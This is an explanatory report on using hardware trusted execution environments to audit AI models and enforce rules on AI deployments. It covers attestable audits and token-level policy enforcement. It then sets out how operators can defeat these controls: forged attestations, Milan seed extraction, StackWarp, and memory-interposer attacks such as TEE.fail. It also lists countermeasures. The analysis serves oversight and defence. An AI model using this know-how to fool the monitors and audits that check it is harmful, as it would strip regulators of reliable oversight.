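A regulator might require companies to use only AI models that have passed a safety audit. The developer may not want to give the auditor the model's weights, and the auditor may not want to show the developer the test questions, since the developer could train the model on them. A hardware TEE can run the test without revealing the weights to the auditor or the questions to the developer.

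Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built such a system in AWS Nitro Enclaves. It has three stages:

1. If the model is too large, an enclave *quantizes* it, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. The enclave then signs a statement that links the hash of the smaller model to that of the original.
2. The developer and the auditor check an enclave's attestation and send it the encrypted model, test program and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record of the model's hash, the test's hash and the result.
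3. Another enclave offers the model to users. It refuses to load a model whose hash differs from the audited one, and it signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result.

The third stage enforces the rule. A company that substitutes an unaudited model cannot get an attestation from the enclave for that model's answers, though it could still offer the model elsewhere without one.

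Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising text and responding to toxic messages. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The enclave and ordinary processors ran a quantized version, and the GPU ran the model at higher precision. A token is a word or part of a word:

| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 8 cores | GPU |
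|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave itself reduced the speed by only about 10%, but it doubled the price because it needed a larger machine, with some processor cores left outside the enclave. The lack of a GPU reduced the speed far more. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU.

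By the researchers' own prices, the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's introduction gives the GPU figure as 21.7, which matches the ordinary processor's cost relative to the GPU. The researchers expect a version with a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times.

The signed statement from the first stage proves that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. The higher-precision model answered 58.9% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 51.4% for the model in the enclave, so a regulator should require the company to deploy the same version that the auditor tested. Smaller gaps in accuracy are weaker evidence that two versions differ, since the three runs without a GPU varied by up to four percentage points, partly because of random choices in generating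 the answers.

A later project, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), used a confidential GPU and a commercial model. It tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on Google Cloud, with an Intel TDX confidential VM and an H100. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on verifying AI systems, ran the evaluation using unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

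The system runs code only after both sides have approved it. Either side can keep part of its code secret if software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Whoever rents the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power.

The researchers acknowledge that the test fell short of this design. Gemini's software relied on proprietary functions that would have been too hard to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or restrict it to the approved list, but agreed to go ahead. Outsiders cannot reproduce the exact build of the operating system. AVERI also wanted to keep its questions from Google, the model's owner, but Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI had to trust Google for part of the evidence that the questions were safe.

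The project is still a notable demonstration because two organizations used it to protect their assets from each other, a valuable model on one side and a secret benchmark on the other. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5% from a 2023 NVIDIA article, but did not measure it themselves. In their experience, legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing overhead.

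### What the overhead figures compare

The reported overheads range from about 5% to 36%, but each one has a different starting point:

| System | Reported overhead | Compared with | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail (Jin and colleagues) | 34% more time | The same agent and guardrail without an enclave | AWS Nitro |
| Omega (Bodea and colleagues) | 36% or 7% more time per turn | Containers or ordinary VMs | AMD SEV-SNP and H100, without privilege-level isolation |
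| *Airlock* | 7% more time, or 11% with the outside ledger | Agent and enforcement point in one emulated confidential VM | Board without CCA |
| AgenTEE (Abdollahi and colleagues) | Up to 5.14% more time | Ordinary processes | Board without CCA |
| MemTrust (Zhou and colleagues) | Less than 20% | The same workload without a TEE | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Attestable audits (Schnabl and colleagues) | 10% fewer tokens per second | Ordinary processor with the same number of cores | AWS Nitro |

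These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the systems because they depend on how long the rest of the work takes. Airlock's overhead is a small percentage because its agents spent most of their time waiting for a remote language model, and the same software would show a higher percentage with a faster model. The number of seconds added is often more informative, and none of the delays per request would matter to a company that pays a few invoices an hour.

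In the test by Schnabl and colleagues, the GPU produced a token about every 5 milliseconds. At that rate, if the enforcement point had to act on every token, a policy check as slow as Omega's would make the output about nine times slower.

### Ethical Hyper-Velocity

Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV), the design by Sharma for a "hardware-rooted" enforcement point, does act on every token. A language model gives each possible next token a score and then picks one, usually favouring high scores. EHV would turn the policy into a formal grammar that determines which tokens may come next. Before the model chooses, the enforcement point would adjust each token's score L as follows:

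L′ = L if the grammar allows the token, and −∞ if it does not

A score of −∞ means a probability of zero, so the model cannot choose a forbidden token. Sharma's example is an AI system that recommends cancer drugs for children. If a regulator cuts the maximum dose from 1.5 to 0.75 milligrams per square metre of body surface, the model can no longer write a higher one. But the grammar controls only the form of an action. A permitted dose that is dangerous in combination with another drug would pass, and the log would record it as compliant.

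Unlike the other systems, EHV has no measurements from a real or emulated TEE. The evidence for it is Sharma's mathematical model of the enforcement logic, in which none of the 324 distinct states allowed a forbidden action. The model included policy updates and network failures, but only one agent and three actions: a safe dose, an unsafe dose and a case for a human to decide. Such a check can find errors in the logic, but it assumes that the TEE works and does not measure speed.

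Sharma wants each EHV check to take less than a millisecond but puts remote attestation at more than 200 milliseconds, so EHV would attest its policy only once per period, for example every 60 seconds. Sharma calculates that a large hospital system could carry out up to 8,194 actions under an outdated rule before the next period began. An emergency signal could shorten this delay.

It is also unclear where the check would run. Sharma's architecture diagram puts it in the processor's protected memory, with the model on an untrusted GPU, but in the discussion of threats, the GPU adjusts the scores. If an untrusted GPU adjusted them, whoever controls the host might be able to switch the check off. If the processor did, the GPU would have to send it the scores for every token, and only tests on real hardware could show whether that fits within a millisecond.

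On machines without a TEE, EHV falls back to auditing actions after they happen. An audit could reveal an excessive dose or a forbidden $5,000 payment, but by then the patient might have received the drug and the money would be gone. This fallback gives up more protection than it has to, because an ordinary process separate from the agent could still block forbidden actions in advance, although the machine's administrator could override it.

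## How have hardware TEEs failed, and what does that mean when the regulated party owns the machine?

Researchers have repeatedly broken systems that rely on hardware TEEs. Some failures came from mistakes in the software around the TEE, some from flaws in the processor, and some from cheap devices attached to a server's memory. Developers can correct the software mistakes, and chipmakers have fixed many of the processor flaws. But Intel and AMD offer no fix for the physical attacks, which is a serious problem when a rule is meant to restrain the company that owns the server.

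### Mistakes in WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta's Private Processing runs WhatsApp's AI features, such as message summaries, in AMD SEV-SNP confidential VMs so that not even Meta can read the messages. Before the launch, Meta had the security firm Trail of Bits review the system. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes four of the eight in detail:

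| Problem | What an attacker could do | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The VM loaded some settings after the hardware had measured it | A Meta insider could use a setting to run hostile code inside the VM | Reject dangerous settings |
| The measurement left out tables that describe the machine's devices to the operating system | Someone who controlled the hypervisor could invent a device with access to private memory | Verify the tables at startup, so that tampering changes the measurement |
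| The app believed the firmware version stated in the report | Someone who had compromised old firmware could claim to run a corrected version | Take the version from AMD's signed certificate |
| The report contained no fresh value from the app | Someone who broke into one TEE once could reuse its report and keys on a fake server indefinitely | Include the connection's nonce in every report |

The first two problems broke the integrity of the code and the secrecy of the data, while the attestation stayed valid. In the payment example, an administrator could have loaded code that ignores the $500 limit, and the key server would still have released the bank key.

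Two of the other high-severity findings were missing hardware checks. The system did not verify that a report came from one of Meta's own machines, and the software that ran the language models did not verify the GPU's attestation. Trail of Bits also found that outsiders could not reproduce the VM's image, so they could not connect the measurement to source code.

Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partially. It left the other eight, all of low or informational severity, unfixed and gave a reason for each. Its fix for reused reports, a nonce, stops attackers from replaying an old report, but Sardar and colleagues later showed that it does not stop them from relaying a new report from a genuine TEE.

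Trail of Bits attributes these flaws to deployment, not to the TEE model, and expects other teams to repeat them. The unmeasured device tables are already a wider problem. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Google publishes no signed reference values for these tables on its cloud, so customers there cannot tell a genuine table from a malicious one.

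Meta invited the review and had good reason to fix the problems it found. A company that wants to evade a rule might leave a setting unmeasured on purpose, and a regulator would have trouble proving intent.

### Flaws at the enclave's boundary

An SGX application usually keeps some functions inside the enclave and others outside. If the enclave uses whatever an outside function returns without checking it, an attacker can misuse the enclave without breaking the hardware. The attacker may only need access to the surrounding application's process.

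Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, judges such a divided program by comparing it with a reference version that keeps every function inside the enclave. The comparison uses three properties:

- *Relative integrity* means that an attacker can only cause sequences of trusted inputs and effects that could also occur in the reference version.
- *Relative security* means that the program leaks only what the reference version could also leak.
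- *Relative robustness* requires relative integrity, and also that the reference version can reproduce each leak together with the effects that accompanied it.

Suppose the payment enclave stores the manager's approvals but uses an index outside the enclave to find the one for a $5,000 payment. If the enclave doesn't check the result, the host can direct it to the approval for a different payment. The reference version would never use the wrong approval, so the divided program lacks relative integrity. Checking that the approval names the right payment would fix the problem.

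Dongol applied the three properties to models of two published attacks on SGX programs and to a hypothetical password token. One of the attacks was on Secret Network, a blockchain that processes confidential transactions in SGX enclaves:

| Program | What the host could do | What fails | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample program for encrypted connections | Choose the key that encrypts the user's data | All three properties | The enclave keeps its own list of connections |
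| Secret Network, with a trial transfer | Learn whether a balance covers a secret amount, without completing the transfer | Robustness only | Reveal the outcome only with proof that the transfer is public |
| Secret Network, with an altered balance | Learn more about the secret amount, or make a valid transfer fail | All three properties | Also verify the stored balance |
| One-time password token | Restore an old counter, so that the token issues the same password twice | Integrity and robustness | Keep the counter's version in memory that resists replay |

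The token has the same weakness as a payment enclave that stores its daily total on a disk the administrator controls. After the researchers reported the attack, Secret Network adopted the fix for trial transfers, but as of 2024 it had not adopted the fix for altered balances.

Dongol proved these results in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks mathematical proofs. The proofs are strong evidence about the models, but the models simplify the real programs and omit side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly, such as through timing. A program with all three properties would still be vulnerable to flaws in the processor.

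### The attestation secret in AMD's Milan processors

On an AMD processor, the key that signs attestation reports comes from a secret seed in the chip. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract this seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. Earlier researchers had used physical equipment.

The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which server owners can often do remotely through a management controller. These conditions are hard for an outsider to meet but routine for the server's operator, and AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand attacks by the operator.

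With the seed, an attacker can compute the signing key for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not yet released, and sign a report with any measurement. The company in the payment example could run a program with a $50,000 limit and present a valid report for the approved program. Requiring recent firmware, the relying party's usual defence, would not help.

The attack combines two flaws. The first lets an attacker run code on the AMD Secure Processor under old firmware. AMD disclosed this flaw in 2021 and released an update that gave corrected firmware different signing keys, which the old firmware could not compute. That defence worked until Shen and Qin found the second flaw, which exposes the seed from which all the keys are derived.

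AMD published a security brief about the first part of the attack in May 2026. In April, it had told the researchers that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary" on the second part because it depends on a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This argument is weak because that flaw is in permanent code on the chip, so no update can remove it, and an attacker can always reinstall the old firmware.

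AMD's later Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs have an extra check that blocks the first step. A relying party that needs protection from the host should therefore stop accepting reports from Milan processors. Reports signed with a cloud company's own key are no safer, because AMD delivers that key under the protection of the chip's key.

### StackWarp

Unlike the Milan attack, which breaks attestation, *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, presents a software attack on SEV-SNP that breaks the integrity of a program while it runs. It corrupts the stack pointer, which the processor uses to track where a program stores temporary data and where it should resume after a function finishes.

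*StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026), an announcement from the researchers' institute, says that an attacker can change the results of functions, skip password checks and eventually take over the whole VM. The researchers demonstrated attacks on cryptographic keys and on two common programs that control access to a computer. An attacker could likewise make the payment check return "approved" for $5,000, and the attestation would not reveal it.

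The attacker must control the hypervisor, and the server must have simultaneous multithreading (which lets two programs share one processor core) switched on. Theobald lists Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists most EPYC processors from Milan onwards but not the first two generations, Naples and Rome, which predate SEV-SNP. AMD's list is therefore the relevant one for the kind of confidential VMs discussed here.

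AMD rates the flaw 3.2 out of 10 ("low") on one version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 ("medium") on another. The low score partly reflects the privileges the attacker needs. That makes sense for most software, but it understates the harm to a TEE, which is meant to keep out people with those privileges. AMD also rated the flaw as causing no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers attacked secret keys.

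AMD released corrected microcode, the processor's internal software, in July 2025, six months before public disclosure. For most affected processors, it later published the minimum version numbers that a relying party should require in an attestation. Shen and Qin list several earlier software attacks on SEV-SNP that AMD also answered with updates and higher version numbers.

This system works as long as nobody can falsify the reported version. On Milan, the owner can do so by extracting the seed, and could then leave StackWarp unpatched while signing a report that lists the patched version.

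### Three physical attacks on memory

A server's processor exchanges data with its memory chips through connections on the motherboard. An *interposer* is a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket, where it can observe or alter the data passing through. In 2025, researchers published three attacks using interposers. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of memory:

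| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | TEEs attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | Forged SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Forged SGX and TDX attestations; a program's signing key stolen from an AMD confidential VM |

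Battering RAM followed BadRAM, a 2024 attack on AMD's protections that, according to SecurityWeek, used $10 worth of equipment. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says the new attack shows that the underlying hardware is still exposed. The interposer behaves normally during the startup checks and starts the attack afterwards (The Hacker News, 2025). It can then corrupt protected memory or restore old contents, such as the morning's payment total. Intel says the researchers could read and write protected memory on SGX as they wished.

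WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory, but that is enough to defeat attestation because it can expose the secret key that attestation depends on. Recent server processors always produce the same ciphertext when they encrypt the same data at the same address. The WireTap researchers used this to recover a signing key in less than 45 minutes, according to the Ritual developer's essay. They then joined Secret Network's test network with a forged attestation and received the secret seed that its members share.

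Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the method to DDR5. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment would cost about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. They extracted an Intel key from a fully updated machine and could then sign any SGX or TDX report without running anything in a TEE. According to the essay, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust rating.

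If the bank accepts a payment key based on an attestation, a forger could register a key held by an ordinary program that enforces no limit. An output filter would be just as easy to fake. Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, then ran AI software without any TEE protection. This worked because they had also forged the CPU's report, which should have shown what program was using the GPU.

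On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted a signing key from a widely used cryptographic library running inside a confidential VM. AMD's ciphertext hiding protects against the hypervisor but not against an interposer. The researchers also took a key directly from a Secret Network enclave. A bank key could therefore be at risk even if the attestation keys were safe.

TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes according to the essay, and three minutes according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Schneier on Security also notes that the attacker must compromise the operating system's kernel. This hinders a dishonest technician, but the server's owner already controls the kernel.

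### What the chipmakers promise

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. It says the research does not change Intel's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

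Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update could change how its current processors encrypt memory, so Intel could not repair the chips already in use even if it changed its mind. The researchers expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. By contrast, a server affected by a software flaw such as StackWarp can become trustworthy again once its processor is updated.

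The chipmakers' position is reasonable for their main market. A company that rents a confidential VM wants protection from other customers, intruders and dishonest administrators. Large cloud companies also guard their buildings well. The Ritual developer says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, so a stranger with an interposer is unlikely to reach a server.

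The position leaves a gap when people use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. BuilderNet, part of the system that assembles transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, handles millions of dollars a month and relies on TDX to stop its operators from cheating. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection.

### When the owner is the adversary

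A regulator that imposes a spending limit or an output filter on a company's own servers is in the same position as BuilderNet's users. The company can administer the operating system, replace the firmware and open the case. It can also take its time, practise on spare machines and choose which processors to buy.

Gloria Z (2026) examines this problem for international agreements on AI in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. The paper came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and does not necessarily reflect the institute's views. In ordinary commercial use, Gloria Z writes, cameras and locked cages help deter physical attacks. Under a treaty, however, the audited party holds the chips and may be a state with influence over their manufacturer, so extracting keys from the memory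 connections would be one of the easier ways to cheat.

Gloria Z is still fairly optimistic. Customers want private AI services, and companies are already building them on confidential VMs. An auditor could use the same evidence to verify that a service applies its safety filters and keeps its logs, without reading anyone's conversations. Gloria Z thinks the security flaws are numerous but fixable, and that the biggest problem is the difficulty of auditing the hardware. Outsiders cannot inspect how a chipmaker designs its chips, installs their secret keys or guards the keys that certify them.

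Although the technology can be fixed over time, the affected servers already in data centres cannot. A rule that takes effect next year would have to rely largely on those servers.

Civil liberties groups have made a similar criticism of Private Processing. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) contrast server-side AI with end-to-end encryption in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. End-to-end encryption mathematically guarantees that the company running a messaging service cannot read the messages. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the user's device. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, which introduces an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, says that confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful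 as Meta itself.

These critics want to protect messages from Meta, but their objection applies equally to AI governance, because in both cases the TEE has to constrain the company that operates it. The main difference is that WhatsApp could avoid the problem by running AI on the user's phone, whereas a regulator usually cannot move a company's model to the regulator's own machine.

Some people object to the goal as well as the technology. In a discussion of *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, one reader argued that knowing what code runs in the large data centres would be only marginally helpful. Another rejected TEEs entirely because companies had spent decades using them to restrict what people could do with their own devices. This second objection, which resembles the earlier criticism of "Trusted Computing", is a reason to limit which machines a rule covers,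 but it doesn't affect whether the hardware can enforce the rule.

### Proof of location

One response to the physical attacks is to accept evidence only from machines in well-guarded buildings, but an ordinary attestation doesn't show whether a machine is in one. The Ritual developer notes that anyone could run Google's published firmware on a suitable server at home and get a TDX attestation that looks the same as one from Google's cloud.

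The essay compares several ways to add the missing evidence:

- *Signatures from the cloud company.* Attestations from Microsoft's Azure and AWS Nitro already show which cloud a machine belongs to. Google had no equivalent for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines, though it was reportedly working on one.
- *Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement.* The operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. Resetting the processor gives it a new identifier and cancels the old statement, which would help after a key theft. Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and no one had announced a version for AMD.
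- *Proof of Cloud.* Members of an alliance confirm in person that a provider holds a particular processor. This does not require the provider's cooperation in signing anything, but somebody has to check each processor individually.

According to the essay, every blockchain network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already had controls beyond attestation on who could join or added them. These projects had strong commercial reasons to rely on attestation alone, so their decision not to is good evidence that attestation is not enough when strangers own the machines.

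Proof of location works well if the regulated company rents its servers from a cloud provider that would not help it cheat. It does little if the company owns the data centre, and the same is true of the proof that *TEE Anchor* proposes. The regulator could instead require the company to place the enforcement point, or the server that releases its keys, in somebody else's building.

A government may be able to compel the cloud provider too. The essay notes that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to reveal the demand. It suggests that orders to both the cloud provider and the chipmaker could defeat a TEE completely, but calls this speculative because it assumes that chipmakers keep copies of their processors' secret keys. The possibility matters a great deal for a treaty between rival states but little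 for a domestic spending limit.

### Inspectors and seals

If the server has to stay in the company's building, a regulator could put it in a tamper-evident enclosure, a case or seal that shows damage when someone opens it. All three interposer attacks require access to the motherboard, so an intact seal would be good evidence that nobody had carried out any of them since the inspector applied the seal.

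An inspection without a seal would be much weaker. The company could attach an interposer for an hour, extract the key and remove the device, leaving nothing for an inspector to find, and then use the key for months. The seal would also have to be in place before the company could tamper with the server. Otherwise, the inspector would have to replace the processor or its keys before sealing the server. Repairs would make sealing harder, because technicians have to open servers to replace faulty memory. A seal also would not prevent the attack on Milan, which needs no physical access.

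Inspectors can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the TEE's keys. Gloria Z suggests several methods:

- The auditor picks some of the company's declared computations at random and repeats them to see whether the results match.
- The auditor asks a GPU for a calculation that uses the declared model's weights. A GPU that does not have those weights in memory cannot answer in time.
- Meters on the power supply and network reveal activity that does not fit the company's declarations, since training and ordinary use have different patterns.

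These methods could also reveal hidden computing, such as a second, unfiltered copy of a model, which even a perfect TEE would not detect. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, whose owner hides 1% of them. The time needed to reach 10²⁴ operations, a threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, would be:

10²⁴ ÷ (100 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

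The inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 99% of the computing power, and Gloria Z says there is no settled way to do this. Researchers have tried some of the protocols with small models, but not yet with the largest models or in working data centres.

Better hardware might eventually reduce the need for inspectors. The Ritual developer describes a research programme, expected to take four years, on chips that regenerate their keys from tiny physical variations in the silicon. Probing tends to destroy these variations. Gloria Z points to open chip designs, such as OpenTitan, that can be examined by outsiders, though outsiders would still need evidence that the factory built the chip from the published design.

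### More than one vendor

Gloria Z thinks parties to a treaty would probably not accept a system that relied only on chipmakers from one country. One solution is to require evidence from two vendors. The bank could demand two signatures on every payment, one from an enforcement point in an AMD TEE and one from another in an Intel TEE. An attacker who had extracted a Milan seed could then forge only the AMD signature. This would also protect against a chipmaker that secretly certified a false key.

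Using both an Intel and an AMD server would be much less effective against physical attacks. Researchers have used interposers against both, so an owner with both servers could attack each in turn. Attacking the second would take more work but little new expertise. Placing the second server with an independent operator would help more, because the company would then need that operator's cooperation to attack it.

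Adding machines also makes secrets harder to protect. The Ritual developer points out that if several operators run the same computation, one honest operator can expose a false result, but if they all hold the same secret, one dishonest operator can leak it. A second enforcement point with its own signing key makes the $500 limit stronger, but a second copy of a model's weights gives a thief another place to steal them.

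### Is a broken TEE better than a simulation?

The answer depends on the attacker's access. The table compares a simulated enclave inside the agent's process with a hardware TEE that keeps the agent outside:

| Access level | Simulated enclave | Hardware TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Can enforce the rule | Can enforce the rule |
| Process | Fails | Holds if the enclave checks everything it receives from outside |
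| Administrator | Fails | Holds if the measurement covers every setting that could change the program |
| Host | Fails | Holds against the known attacks if the processor is up to date, but not on Milan |
| Physical | Fails | Fails against an interposer on many recent Intel and AMD servers |

A hardware TEE is clearly better than a simulated enclave against a misbehaving agent or a rogue administrator. The mistakes that expose a TEE to these threats, such as those in Private Processing, are in software that developers can correct and auditors can examine. No correction to a simulated enclave would keep an administrator out.

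At the host level, protection depends on the processor generation. An updated Zen 5 server offers protection that no simulation can, but if the owner of a Milan server can replace its firmware, they can forge its reports as freely as those of a simulated enclave. A relying party that accepts both processors gets only the weaker one's protection, because a dishonest company will choose Milan.

For a company with physical access to the machine, forging a hardware TEE's report differs from forging a simulated enclave's mostly in effort and risk. Anyone with a laptop can forge a report from Intel's simulation mode. To forge a TDX report, a company has to obtain an interposer, open a server and rely on everyone involved to stay silent. Dionna Glaze, who worked on the transparency of Google's confidential VM firmware, argues in remarks quoted in the essay that a cloud company has little reason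 to betray its customers, because one whistleblower could destroy its business. A regulated company faces a similar risk if the penalties for forgery are severe.

This deterrent does not grow with the size of the company. An extracted Intel key can sign reports for programs running on any processor, so a company with 10,000 servers may need to open only one of them. Chuang and colleagues describe a countermeasure that some blockchain projects are adopting, in which the relying party accepts reports only from listed processors that it knows are in secure locations. A forger would then need the key of a processor on the list.
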